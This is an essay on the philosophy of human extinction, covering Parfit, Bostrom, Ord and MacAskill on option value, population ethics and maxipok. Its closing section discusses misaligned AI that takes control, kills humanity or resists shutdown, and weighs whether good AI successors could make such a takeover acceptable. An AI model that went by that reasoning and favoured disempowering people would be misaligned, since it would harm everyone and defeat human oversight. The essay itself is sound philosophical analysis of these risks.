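That reply relies on people learning more about what is good, as Parfit hoped they would at the end of *Reasons and Persons*. If non-religious ethics has barely begun, people today may be badly wrong about which futures are worth having. Bostrom drew a practical lesson from this possibility in 2013. The lesson fits with Parfit's idea but may not have come from it, since Bostrom did not attribute it to Parfit and his quotation from Parfit stops before the lines about ethics.

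Bostrom concluded that humanity should keep its options open. He thought it should aim for a state with far more knowledge, better judgement, more ability to coordinate, more powerful technology, and uncorrupted values. Technology and coordination would give people more options, knowledge would help them predict the results, and uncorrupted values would lead them to want the right results. An existential catastrophe would prevent all of this, so people have a reason to avoid one even before they know what the best future is.

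A simple example shows how much the option to choose later can be worth. Suppose extinction is worth 0, and the future has a 40 percent chance of being good, worth 100, and a 60 percent chance of being bad, worth −100. If people had to decide now, they should prefer extinction, because continuing has an expected value of −20. But if their descendants could find out which future they faced and end a bad one at once, continuing would be worth 40. Bostrom allowed for that choice in a note, where he wrote that humanity should ideally acquire the means of "collective euthanasia", in the unlikely case that long deliberation favoured it.

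The weakness of the option value argument is that people may be unable to stop a bad future. Let r be the chance that they cannot stop it. Continuing is worth 40 − 60r, which is positive as long as r is below two thirds. If the bad future is ten times worse, at −1,000, the value is 40 − 600r, and extinction is better once r exceeds about 7 percent. The reviewer made this objection to Ord without the numbers, writing that survival could lock humanity into a terrible dystopia "with no option of an early escape via extinction". Option value therefore favours survival only if a permanent dystopia is unlikely enough, or not too much worse than extinction.

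It is also unclear how people could tell whether their values had improved or become corrupted. They would have to judge the change by their old values or their new ones, and either might be mistaken. Bostrom recognised part of this difficulty when he imagined a reliable genie offering humanity any future it wanted, and warned that people might choose one that was badly flawed in ways they couldn't see.

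Ord makes the same idea a stage in his plan for humanity. Humanity first reaches "existential security", a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. It then enters the Long Reflection, a period in which people work out what kind of future would be best before they try to achieve it. They may never reach certainty or complete agreement, but they could decide how much of each is enough. According to The New York Review of Books (2021), Ord hopes that the reflection will "deliver a verdict that stands the test of eternity".

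Ord's plan depends more on progress in ethics than Parfit's comparison does. Parfit only hoped that people might come to agree, while Ord wants humanity to reach at least a working agreement before it proceeds with the rest of its history. If philosophers made no progress in a thousand years, Ord's plan would stall, but Parfit's comparison would still hold for anyone who valued happiness, art or science.

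Ord writes that the reflection "is not the most urgent task", although he sees no harm in beginning it now. The reviewer replied that reaching safety requires some philosophy. People have to decide how to estimate the probability of events that have never happened, how much weight to give a tiny chance of an enormous benefit, and whether to spend more of a limited budget on preventing extinction or preventing dystopia. The last decision depends partly on whether the asymmetry is correct. The reviewer is right about the budget question, because a measure that makes extinction less likely could make a permanent dystopia more likely.

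A long reflection would also need protection from people who did not want to wait. One group could settle other star systems, or impose its values by force, while everyone else was still deliberating. Preventing that might take a powerful world authority, and Bostrom warned that global control strong enough to monitor everyone would risk permanent repression.

### Why should the living care?

Even if Ord has shown that extinction would be very bad, people now alive might still ask why they should make sacrifices to prevent it. In The New York Review of Books, the writer Jim Holt complained that Ord doesn't fully explain why humanity's disappearance "should matter to us, the living". The sacrifices would be for merely possible people, who may never exist unless the sacrifices are made. Holt recognised Ord's reasons as a mixture of the two kinds Parfit had described, utilitarian reasons and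 reasons based on ideal goods. He thought both kinds too moralising to explain why the end of humanity would distress people.

Holt found a better explanation in the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who asked how people would feel if they knew that everyone would die in a century, or that no more babies would be born. Scheffler thought they would be profoundly depressed, because much of what they do has a point only if others come after them. Friendship and games would keep their value, but searching for a cure for cancer or fighting for fairer institutions might seem pointless. On this account, people have a partly selfish reason to want humanity to survive.

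That reason doesn't extend to the distant future. Holt himself mentions the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe will end in billions of years, which audiences find funny. If a cancer researcher's work needs successors for a few centuries, the rest of Parfit's billion years doesn't make that work any more worthwhile. Scheffler's argument supports being strongly concerned about extinction soon, but not Parfit's claim that the loss is so great because history could be so long.

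The American philosopher Robert Adams had suggested another basis in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), his review of *Reasons and Persons*. He criticized Parfit's whole approach to future generations and never mentioned the comparison of the two wars. He doubted that anyone can rank futures containing entirely different people as better or worse overall. Instead, he proposed that people commit themselves to humanity's future, which he described as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". This project includes the search for a more just and peaceful society, the pursuit of knowledge, the arts, and people's hopes for their children and grandchildren.

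These are nearly the same goods that Parfit took from Sidgwick, but they matter to Adams for a different reason. Parfit's second group values them as part of a good outcome, while Adams values them as part of a project people are already engaged in, whose continuity matters just as the shape of a person's whole life does. Someone who holds this view could accept Parfit's ranking without adding up any lives, because a war that killed 99 percent of people would interrupt the project and extinction would end it. On this view, if another intelligent species evolved millions of years after humans had died out, its achievements would not continue the human project, however happy its members were.

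Adams suggested that, if outcomes can be ranked at all, there is some population size above which a larger population with the same quality of life is no better. This would rule out much of the gain that Bostrom calculated from filling space with minds. But the threshold applies to the number of people living at any one time, not to how long history should last, so Parfit's appeal to a billion years could still hold.

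As an answer to Holt, Adams's proposal has the advantage of starting from commitments that many people have. In the surveys by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, the loss of all human progress was among the reasons people endorsed most strongly for thinking extinction bad, though they chose from a list. Adams wrote that caring about the project is not morally optional, but he put off explaining why someone who felt no such commitment ought to have one. He also pointed out that Jonathan Bennett, another philosopher who valued humanity's "great adventure", did not regard it as a matter of obligation.

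Ord's partnership of generations offers part of the missing explanation. People have benefited from what earlier generations built, so gratitude gives them a reason to carry it on, whether or not merely possible people have any claim on them. Holt's criticism doesn't address this part of Ord's case. The blog post *Burkean Longtermism* goes further than Ord by basing concern for the distant future on inheritance instead of equal concern for everyone at all times. Ord writes that he is most confident in the reasons based on the present and the future, so he relies less on the part of his case that best answers Holt.

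## How did MacAskill use Parfit, and where did he depart from Bostrom and Ord?

Bostrom and Ord used Parfit's comparison to explain why extinction would be so bad. MacAskill cites it in chapter 8 of *What We Owe the Future*, on population ethics, where the endnotes give page 453 of Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*. Chapter 5 covers asteroids, engineered diseases and war between great powers, but none of its 87 endnotes mentions Parfit. *What We Owe the Past*, a critical review in the journal Logos, remarks on how long MacAskill takes to introduce the philosopher he engages with most.

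This placement shows that MacAskill thinks the badness of extinction depends on a theory about creating people, which Parfit's last two pages did not use. In a passage that Crooked Timber (2023) quotes, he calls the publication of Parfit's book the "watershed moment" for population ethics, the field that has most shaped his worldview. He says the field is crucial for longtermism because it greatly affects how people should evaluate the end of civilisation. Crooked Timber disputes the history, because governments and political economists from William Petty to Malthus had long studied how large a population should be, but that doesn't affect the argument.

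In his first chapter, MacAskill also adapted an example from Parfit. A hiker leaves broken glass on a trail, and a child later cuts herself on it. MacAskill thinks it makes no difference whether this happens in a week or in a century. The example supports caring about people who will exist whatever the hiker does. It doesn't show that their existence is good, so someone could accept it and still think extinction would be no loss.

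MacAskill asks readers to accept a much smaller future population than Bostrom did. If humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, and keeps its present population, eighty trillion people are still to come. That is less than a hundredth of Bostrom's estimate for humans who never leave the Earth, but it is ten thousand people for each person alive today.

### A longer future or a better one

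If civilisation lasts T years and its average value per year is v, the future is worth T × v, and people can raise that value by increasing either number. MacAskill calls work to increase T "civilisational safeguarding" and a lasting change in v a "trajectory change". He took the second term from Beckstead, who had used it for both kinds of change, and narrowed its meaning with Beckstead's permission.

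MacAskill judges any lasting change by multiplying its significance, persistence and contingency. Significance is how much value a state of affairs adds while it lasts. Persistence is how long it lasts. Contingency is the share of that time for which the world would not otherwise have been in that state. MacAskill devised the test with Aron Vallinder, and the philosopher Teruji Thomas developed it further.

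The book's longest historical case is the abolition of slavery. Suppose a world without slavery is better by one unit a year and lasts a million years. If abolition would have come 300 years later without the early abolitionists, its contingency is 0.0003, and they added 300 units. If slavery would otherwise have lasted the whole million years, they added a million units.

MacAskill thinks slavery might never have ended without the abolitionists. Plant (2023) finds this hard to believe in his review, *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*. Many people came to similar ideas about the rights of women, gay people and animals at around the same time, so Plant thinks that without such movements, the same changes would have come decades later. For abolition, he offers 300 years as a generous estimate. Ending slavery 300 years sooner would be a magnificent achievement, but a disappointing one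 for a book about the next million years.

Plant may well be right about the most likely case, but MacAskill's argument requires only a modest chance that Plant is wrong. If there was a one in ten chance that slavery would have been permanent without the abolitionists, and it would otherwise have ended 300 years later, their expected contribution is about 100,000 units, nearly all of it from the case where slavery is permanent. But historians have no good way to tell a chance of one in ten from one in ten thousand, and at one in ten thousand the expected contribution falls to about 400 units.

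### Is it good to add happy people?

The same test shows why the chapter on population ethics matters so much. Extinction is as persistent as anything can be, but its significance depends on whether the missing lives would have added value. Many people feel they would not. Narveson, whose person-affecting view Parfit had discussed, wrote that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. MacAskill calls this the intuition of neutrality.

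MacAskill argues against neutrality with an example that follows the work of John Broome, one of his doctoral supervisors. A woman is considering pregnancy. If she conceives now, a temporary condition will give her child a life of frequent migraines, though one well worth living. If she waits, she will have a different child without migraines. The first child's life might have a value of 70 and the second's a value of 80.

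According to neutrality, having the child with migraines and having the healthy child are each exactly as good as having no child. If two options are each exactly as good as a third, they are as good as each other, so it should make no difference whether she waits. But waiting is plainly better, so neutrality must be false.

The argument is valid, but it assumes that "neutral" means "equally good". A defender of neutrality can say that having a child is not better than, worse than, or equally as good as having none, because the options are not precisely comparable. This could be true of both children even though having the healthy child is the better choice. MacAskill says in a note that he sets this possibility aside to keep the chapter manageable.

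The revised view has a serious problem, which Broome had pointed out. Suppose the woman waits and has the healthy child, but this makes an existing person worse off by 5. That is still better in total well-being than having the child with migraines and harming nobody, because 80 − 5 is more than 70. On the revised view, having the child with migraines is no worse than having no child, so having the healthy child and harming someone can't be worse than having no child either. Adding a person was supposed not to count, but here it makes up for harming someone else.

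Another defence treats the duty as conditional. If the woman has a child, she should have the one with the better life, but she has no duty to have a child. Similarly, people should keep the promises they make but needn't make promises in order to keep them. Frick's *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014) defends such a view at length, as part of a case for the asymmetry between creating miserable lives and creating happy ones. Anyone who accepts a conditional duty can explain why the woman should wait without ranking all three outcomes on one scale. MacAskill's case doesn't refute that position, because he starts by asking which outcomes are better.

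Plant makes a related complaint about the book's claim that "future people count". Most people in the far future are hypothetical, since whether they exist depends on what people do now. Plant asks how anyone can benefit or harm a hypothetical person any more than a fictional one like James Bond. He thinks MacAskill should have said openly that hypothetical people count, a premise many readers would have questioned.

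Plant also argues that, because of the Non-Identity Problem, nobody can keep the book's promise to make the lives of far-future people go better. MacAskill accepts that present actions change who will exist. He estimates one conception for every 29,000 days of human life. By that figure, a policy that slightly alters the daily routine of a city of 2.9 million people affects about 100 conceptions a day. He answers, as Parfit did, that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone in particular. Plant recognises this answer but notes that it relies on the total view, or something close to it, which MacAskill defends in about four pages.

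### How MacAskill treats the Repugnant Conclusion

The total view leads to the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit spent much of his career trying to avoid. MacAskill is prepared to accept it. He was one of 29 philosophers who signed a statement that a theory can't be decisively rejected just because it leads to this conclusion.

His notes refer to *In Defence of Repugnance*, a 2008 paper in which the philosopher Michael Huemer reached the conclusion in two steps. He starts with one million people whose lives are worth 100 each. The first step raises each of their lives to 101 and adds 99 million people with lives worth 1. This seems to be an improvement, because everyone in the original population is better off and the new lives are worth living. The second step gives all 100 million people lives worth 3. This also seems to be an improvement, because the total rises from 200 million to 300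 million, the average rises, and everyone is equal. If both steps are improvements, a population of 100 million people with lives worth 3 is better than one of one million with lives worth 100.

Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting a step in the argument or denying that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next. Huemer argues that every theory designed to avoid the conclusion has consequences that are even harder to believe, so people should give up the intuition against it. The blog Astral Codex Ten keeps the intuition and rejects the reasoning, objecting that people would have to be sadder and poorer than they might have been to fill the world with others who would not have been harmed if nobody had created them. This objection relies on neutrality again, so Huemer's defence of the total view is only as strong as the case against neutrality.

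MacAskill doesn't rely on the total view alone. In the Conversations with Tyler interview *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, he said that he is not a utilitarian because people should have some belief in several moral views and compromise between them. In population ethics, this leads him to what he calls a low but positive critical level, meaning that a new life makes the world better only if its well-being is above a certain point. If that point is 5, a life worth 50 adds 45 and a life worth 3 subtracts 2. Huemer's final population of 100 million would then be bad instead of good. The drawback is that adding people whose lives are worth living can make the world worse.

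The critical level also changes the case against extinction. If N people would live in the future with average well-being w, and the critical level is c, the value lost through extinction is N(w − c). A future in which the average life is just worth living would therefore make the world worse, and more so the more people lived in it.

### Will the future be good?

The argument that extinction is bad therefore rests on two premises that MacAskill states openly: creating good lives makes the world better, and the future will be good on balance. Parfit's utilitarians needed both, but Parfit defended neither in his last two pages. MacAskill devotes chapter 9 to the second.

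MacAskill begins with people alive today. About 5 percent of the world's population rate their lives at 0 or 1 on a ladder from 0 to 10, and another 5 percent at 2. A British study suggests that a life stops being worth living at around that level, which would mean that most people's lives are above neutral. He warns that the study had only 70 participants and that some of them misunderstood the question. About half gave answers implying that no point on the ladder was below neutral.

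MacAskill is also cautious about some favourable evidence. In one large survey, 74 percent of respondents had felt more positive than negative feelings the previous day, and 18 percent had felt more negative than positive ones. But the survey did not measure how strong the feelings were, and a depressed person can still smile once in a day. He prefers studies that ask people which parts of their day they would skip if they could. People might skip pleasant journeys because they are impatient to arrive, but he replies that people skip about as much when they look back on a day that is already over, and that happier people skip less.

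Counting animals makes the present world look much worse. MacAskill estimates in his notes that slaughterhouses probably scald millions of chickens alive each year. He also thinks few wild animals have lives good enough to pass his critical level, so on his own view it is bad that most of them exist. The present world is therefore weak evidence that a larger future would be good.

MacAskill's main reason for optimism is that people sometimes do good for its own sake but rarely do evil for its own sake. As people gain knowledge and power, they should get more of what they aim at, and more of them aim at good than at evil. The weakness of this argument is that much of the worst suffering is a by-product. Farmers force-feed geese to produce foie gras, not to make the geese suffer. Malevolent people also sometimes gain power, as MacAskill acknowledges in discussing Mao and other tyrants. The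 argument gives reason to think the very worst futures are less likely, but it gives much less assurance about futures in which people are merely indifferent to suffering they cause.

MacAskill concludes that the continued survival of civilisation has positive expected value, but less than 1 percent of the value of the best feasible future. He describes this as his biggest disagreement with Ord, who thinks that if humanity avoids major catastrophe for the next few centuries, it has about an even chance of achieving something close to the best future.

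The two estimates lead to different priorities. Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the best future is worth 100. If survival is worth 50 on average, as Ord's odds suggest, then going from extinction to survival gains 50, as much as going from survival to the best future. If survival is worth 1, the first step gains 1 and the second gains 99. MacAskill wrote in 2022 that trajectory changes had over a hundred times the potential upside of safeguarding, though it was often less clear how to make progress on them. He already preferred not to use the language of existential risk, mainly for this reason.

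MacAskill also thinks the danger is smaller than Ord does. He put the risk of civilisation ending this century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, and added about 3 percent for misaligned AI taking control. Ord's total for all existential risks was one in six.

### From survival to flourishing

MacAskill developed this disagreement in *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the research organisation Forethought released in August 2025. He wrote some alone and others with Fin Moorhouse. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), which announced the series, he observed that altruists who think about the future tend to focus on survival. He thought a surviving humanity would probably achieve only a small fraction of what was possible, so he suggested that these altruists might do better to work on flourishing.

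The two aims are hard to separate in practice. In March 2025, members of the effective altruism movement debated whether to put their next unit of effort into preventing extinction or into improving the future by other means. In the *Discussion Thread* (2025), Peter Wildeford objected that the division was less clear than people thought, because much of the risk of global catastrophe doesn't come from literal extinction. A war that left survivors under a worse government would lower v without ending T, and people who worked to prevent that war would be pursuing both aims.

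### Are futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

In January 2026, MacAskill and Guive Assadi made the disagreement with Bostrom explicit in *Beyond Existential Risk*. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the average value of the future if humanity avoids it. If an action changes these to P′ and K′, the expected value of the future changes by

(P′ − P)K + P′(K′ − K).

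The first term is the benefit of making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the benefit of making the remaining futures better. Maxipok concerns only P. Ignoring K is safe if nearly all likely futures are either extremely good or almost worthless, and nothing people do can change this. People could then do little to raise K, and the best action overall would almost always be close to the best at raising P. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy and examine three ways to defend it.

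One defence is the idea, which Bostrom had mentioned, that any sufficiently good civilisation will gradually approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi reply with the example of an immortal dictator, who might learn what is right and not care, or avoid learning it for fear of having to change. In a cleverer version of the defence, even selfish people run out of things to buy for themselves once they are rich enough, and then spend nearly everything on whatever moral aims they have. But some selfish wants have no limit, such as a wish to live as long as possible or to collect galaxies. People with moral aims can also be mistaken about morality, and might fill the galaxies with temples to their god. This reply is convincing, because the defence needs people both to discover what is good and to act on it almost without exception.

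A cap on how good the future can be would also support Dichotomy, because most surviving civilisations might come close to the cap. The cap would have to be low enough for most of them to reach, yet high enough that the present world hasn't reached it. MacAskill and Assadi find a further problem, which is that the cap may not apply to suffering. Making a wonderful society ten times larger may not seem ten times better, but making a hell ten times larger does seem many times worse. If only happiness is capped, the worst futures are far worse than the best are good. Humanity could in principle reach about 10²² star systems. If one flourishing solar system is near the cap, a chance of more than one in 10²² that someone fills all of them with suffering would make survival worse on average than extinction, which is the opposite of what maxipok's supporters want.

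The remaining defence is that the best use of matter and energy is at least a thousand times better than almost any other likely use. A future devoted to it would then be excellent and every other future nearly worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi consider personal reports that could support this claim. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky described the moments before his epileptic fits in similar terms. But perceived brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them, and pleasure may also grow more slowly than its causes.

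They also suggest a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of one's life and a gamble that gives a 0.1 percent chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten neutral years. Taking the certain option seems at least reasonable, which suggests that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times better than those moments. But people did not evolve to judge such things, and MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about this defence.

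Their better argument against it is that different groups may divide up space, a possibility that also counted against Bostrom's defence. If people who wanted to make the best use of resources controlled 30 percent of them, the future would be worth about 30 percent as much as the best possible future, however poorly everyone else used the rest. A small increase in their share would then improve the future slightly. This is the strongest point in the paper, because it means the future could have any value between the worst and the best even if one use of resources is far better than all others.

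Someone could keep maxipok without accepting Dichotomy by holding that only extinction has lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this would justify preventing only extinction, not the other catastrophes Bostrom included. They also think laws enforced by AI, or the first claims to other star systems, might last as long as civilisation does.

Forethought's summary of the paper, *Against Maxipok*, is subtitled "Existential risk isn't everything". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum version objected that MacAskill and Assadi had conflated two claims, since maxipok might be false as a strict claim about which actions are best and still be a valuable heuristic. The objection has some force, because Bostrom called maxipok a rule of thumb in 2013. But a rule of thumb is useful only if following it usually leads to good choices, and whether following maxipok does depends on how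 much the futures in which humanity survives can be improved.

### Two policies

Suppose humanity has a 90 percent chance of survival, and the futures in which it survives are worth, on average, 10 percent as much as the best future. The second figure is more than ten times MacAskill's estimate in 2022. One policy raises the chance of survival by one percentage point. Another leaves that chance unchanged but raises the average value of the futures in which humanity survives from 10 to 15 percent of the best.

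| | Chance of survival | Value if humanity survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither policy | 90% | 10 | 9 |
| Safer future | 91% | 10 | 9.1 |
| Better future | 90% | 15 | 13.5 |

The policy for a better future gains 4.5, which is 45 times as much as the other policy. Even removing the whole 10 percent risk of extinction would gain only 1.

Whether this counts against maxipok depends on how value is distributed across the surviving futures, which average 10. If every surviving future is worth about 10 and none counts as a catastrophe, the better policy doesn't change the chance of catastrophe, and someone following maxipok will choose the safer policy. But suppose a surviving future has a 10 percent chance of being worth 100 and is otherwise worthless. The worthless futures are existential catastrophes on Bostrom's definition, so the better policy raises the chance of avoiding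 catastrophe from 9 to 13.5 percent, while the safer one raises it only to 9.1 percent. Dichotomy is true in that case, so maxipok gives the right answer.

The example also makes the better policy look easier than it is. Nobody knows how to improve the whole future by half, while there are known ways to reduce particular risks, such as monitoring for new diseases. If a policy could permanently raise the average only from 10 to 10.1, it would gain 0.09, slightly less than the safer policy. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that altruists work on any challenge where decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. In this example the threshold is 0.009, which both policies easily exceed.

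MacAskill and Assadi describe their proposal as the next step in a history that began when fears of nuclear winter drew attention to extinction. Bostrom then widened the subject to existential risk, and MacAskill and Assadi would widen it again to any lasting change, for better or worse. Their references include eight works by Bostrom and none by Parfit.

Their argument is consistent with Parfit's ranking. On the scale used above, peace is worth 10, a war that kills 99 percent of people is worth very nearly 10 if the survivors fully recover, and a war that kills everyone is worth 0. The difference between the two wars is still very much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. But Parfit's three outcomes did not include the best possible future. If that future is worth 100, it is 90 better than an ordinary peace, which is about nine times the difference that Parfit thought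 most people overlooked. People who value the "ideal goods" already had a reason to care about that gap, because moral progress was one of those goods and a civilisation could survive for a billion years without it.

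## Does the argument carry over to misaligned AI?

A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ from what its makers or humanity would want. It might take control of the world, kill everyone and carry on with its own projects, or it might leave people alive with no say in what happens. A civilisation surviving for a billion years without any people in it is therefore a serious possibility, though it hardly is with nuclear weapons, the only means of destruction Parfit named. How much value would be lost depends on what the AI did next.

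### The machine that outlives its makers

In 2002, Bostrom twice listed nearly the same mistake, giving faulty goals to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. In the first version, a bang, or sudden extinction, someone asks the first superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In the second, a shriek, an advanced civilisation survives, but a badly programmed superintelligence has taken over and pursues the goals its makers mistakenly gave it. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put the superintelligence one fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in.

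The first version doesn't fit its category well. A bang ends "Earth-originating intelligent life", but the calculating device comes from Earth and is presumably intelligent. If it is also alive in the sense that matters, the example should be classed as a shriek.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a highly intelligent system could have almost any final goal, and that almost any goal would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The danger therefore does not depend on one unlucky instruction. He also imagined a technologically advanced society with nobody conscious in it, where civilisation survives but has lost everything valuable about it. Most people associate the book with a scenario in which a single AI quickly outgrows humanity's combined abilities and takes over. Later work also covers slower transitions and takeovers by many AI systems, as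 MacAskill notes in a passage quoted in Robin Hanson's *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022).

### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from "unaligned" (misaligned) AI at one in ten over the next hundred years, the highest of any single risk in the book. He put engineered pandemics at one in thirty, as The New York Review of Books reports, and nuclear war, Parfit's example, at one in a thousand. AI makes up roughly 60 percent of his total risk of one in six, and nuclear war less than 1 percent. Ord conceded that the case for AI risk was more speculative than the case for any other major risk in the book.

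In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, Ord broke his 10 percent estimate into the product of two probabilities: about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity within the century, and a 20 percent chance that, if they did, humanity would not come through the transition in charge of its future.

The second part measures a loss of control, which could happen without everyone dying. Ord compared humanity's position with that of blackbirds and orangutans, which still exist but whose future depends on humans because humans have abilities they lack. He also described the bad outcome as losing control of the future "in a negative way", which allows for a loss of control that turns out well.

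Ord's figure dates from 2020 and depends on a forecast about technology that many people would now revise. Someone who is certain that AI will surpass humanity this century, but keeps Ord's 20 percent, gets an overall figure of one in five. Ord's later comments are more relevant to the second part. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* summarises his concern that AI systems might speed up their own improvement. A laboratory one year ahead of its rivals could then extend its lead to the equivalent of many years, which would give all of them a stronger reason to race. But he also thinks the United States and China could eventually agree not to build superintelligence. If progress is gradual, increasingly capable systems will make the danger visible to people who now have to take it on trust.

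### What a takeover leaves behind

Let V again be the value of humanity's future, and A the value of the future an AI would build after taking control. Apart from the deaths, a takeover loses V − A. When Parfit considered a war that kills everyone, he in effect set A at zero, because nobody would be left to build a future.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), one of Forethought's *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill writes that an AI that disempowered or killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Someone who calls this bad for the long term has to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one, whereas Parfit's utilitarians only had to believe that a human future would be better than nothing.

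MacAskill directs this point at people who think we can predict the far-future effects of extinction but not of any other event. They can't use that view to justify preventing AI takeover, because they would have to compare a human civilisation with an AI one. If they can do that, he asks, why can't they compare a future dominated by the United States with one dominated by China? One answer is that any two human futures are more alike than a human future and an AI future. MacAskill replies that human futures probably still vary enormously in value. That is fair, but the comparison with an AI future may be easier in one respect, because it might contain no beings with feelings, while both human futures would.

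Human extinction might not leave the world empty either. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out and most other mammals did not, the chance that another species would rebuild civilisation is above one half. If none did, he sees about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, the chance that the region stays empty is one quarter. If the replacements were as good as humans on average, extinction would lose V/4 instead of V. Parfit's ranking of the two wars still holds if survivors would recover, because V/4 is still far larger than the loss from the deaths in the 99 percent war. A nuclear winter severe enough to kill every human might also kill most other mammals, which would make the loss from extinction larger.

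A takeover could therefore be worse than extinction by war. An AI that spread through space would use the room and materials that another species or aliens might have used. If the AI's civilisation had no value, the takeover would destroy all of V, four times the loss in the example above.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want governments to ban the development of superintelligence, expect something like this. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence indifferent to other minds would probably seek a lot of resources and would prevent other civilisations from existing in its region of the universe.

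The less value someone expects from humanity's future, however, the weaker this argument against an AI takeover becomes. MacAskill's introduction to the *Better Futures* series (2025) suggests that a surviving humanity should expect less than 10 percent of the value of the best feasible future. Suppose the human future is worth 10 on a scale where the best is worth 100. An AI civilisation with a one in ten chance of coming close to the best, and otherwise worthless, would have about the same expected value. If human survival is instead worth 50, as Ord's more hopeful odds suggest, the same takeover would lose about 40.

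Yet the same introduction groups misaligned takeover with extinction as futures of roughly zero value. This assumes that A is close to zero, which is the judgement MacAskill later says a person must make before calling a takeover bad. The assumption may be right, but it needs evidence about what the AI would want and whether anyone would be there to enjoy the result.

### Four kinds of takeover

Four cases separate these questions. In the first, an AI kills everyone, and its successors live happily, make discoveries and treat one another justly. In the second, the successors produce similar works but have no experiences. In the third, people survive in comfort but have no power over their future. In the last, the AI creates vast numbers of beings who suffer.

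| Case | Sum of happiness | Ideal goods | Bostrom, 2013 | Ord, 2020 | MacAskill, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy successors with a culture | Little or no long-run loss | Little loss, if their achievements count | No catastrophe if they develop well | No catastrophe if they are moral agents | Could be close to the best future |
| Successors without experience | Total loss | Depends on whether achievement needs experience | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if value needs experience | Close to zero value if value needs experience |
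| Comfortable but powerless humans | Depends on how many live, and what else exists | Probably a partial loss | Catastrophe if most of the potential is gone | Catastrophe if most of the potential is gone | Catastrophe if the whole future is nearly worthless |
| A future full of suffering | Worse than extinction | Severe loss, though some art or science might remain | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Worse than zero |

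In the first case, neither of Parfit's groups has much to regret about the long run. Bostrom's definition isn't limited to humans, so it allows the successors to carry on humanity's potential. Ord's is a little stricter. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings known to respond to moral reasons, but he includes any new moral agents they create. MacAskill allows that AI systems could run a nearly ideal society if they arrived at the right moral view and acted on it. But if an AI killed eight billion people, that would be reason to doubt it had done so.

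The second case divides Parfit's groups. For utilitarians, a universe without experience contains no happiness, whatever its machines build. Admirers of the "ideal goods" have to decide whether a discovery or a work of art has value when nobody is aware of it. In a parable by Soares in the supplement, an AI that has never felt anything fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows that have no audience and in which no two utterances are alike. If novelty and complexity were enough for great art, these shows would qualify. Most people who care about art would surely call them a waste, which suggests that they value art partly because someone can appreciate it. Science is less clear, because a proof of a deep theorem is correct whether or not anyone understands it. Moral progress seems impossible where nothing can matter to anyone.

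In the third case, the size of the loss depends largely on how many people the AI keeps. MacAskill and Assadi's comparison with giant pandas suggests a small reserve. A population of one million, kept for a billion years, would amount to 10¹³ lives of a hundred years each, a thousandth of Bostrom's cautious total for humans on Earth. If the AI kept ten billion people in comfort, a utilitarian who considered only the Earth would see no loss, as with permanent stagnation. A utilitarian who also considered the stars would need to know what the AI was doing with them.

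Suppose the AI was using the distant galaxies well, and they were full of happy beings. People on Earth would still have lost the power to decide their own future. That would be a catastrophe only if human control was worth a great deal in itself, and utilitarians value it only for what it leads to. Parfit's other group, who value ideal goods, have slightly more reason to object, because those goods include progress towards a just community. A community whose members can never remove or overrule their ruler is arguably unjust, even if the ruler is kind. Still, this injustice would be much less bad than losing all future art, science and moral progress.

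Everyone counts the fourth case as a catastrophe, but a future of suffering could be much worse than the definitions require. MacAskill roughly estimates, allowing for uncertainty between moral views, that suffering should have four to ten times the weight of comparable happiness. Suppose a takeover has a 10 percent chance of producing good successors worth V, an 80 percent chance of a worthless future and a 10 percent chance of suffering as intense and widespread as the happiness in V. With equal weights, the average is zero, the same as an empty world. If suffering counts four times as much, the average is −0.3V, which is 1.3V worse than a future worth V.

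### Would good successors make it acceptable?

Some people in the AI industry think good successors would make the end of humanity acceptable. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who imagined AI systems taking over and killing everyone, and asked whether it would be so bad if humans were not the final form of intelligent life. They also cite a New York Times report that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called Elon Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital beings.

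Parfit's reasoning, which made extinction look so much worse than 99 percent death, has the awkward implication that the deaths in an AI takeover are almost irrelevant if something good follows them. Suppose a takeover kills eight billion people who each lose an average of 40 years, or 320 billion years in total. Bostrom's cautious estimate for the future on Earth is 10¹⁸ years of life. If the AI's civilisation would be better than the human one by more than about one part in three million, a utilitarian who simply added up well-being would have to prefer the takeover despite the deaths.

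Yudkowsky and Soares reject that trade. They call the killing of humanity a tragedy whatever comes afterwards, and compare those who would accept it for the sake of their vision to supervillains. This reply appeals to the wrong done to the living, so it needs a moral premise missing from Parfit's comparison. Someone who thinks that people have rights, or that killing is worse than failing to create new lives, can easily accept the reply.

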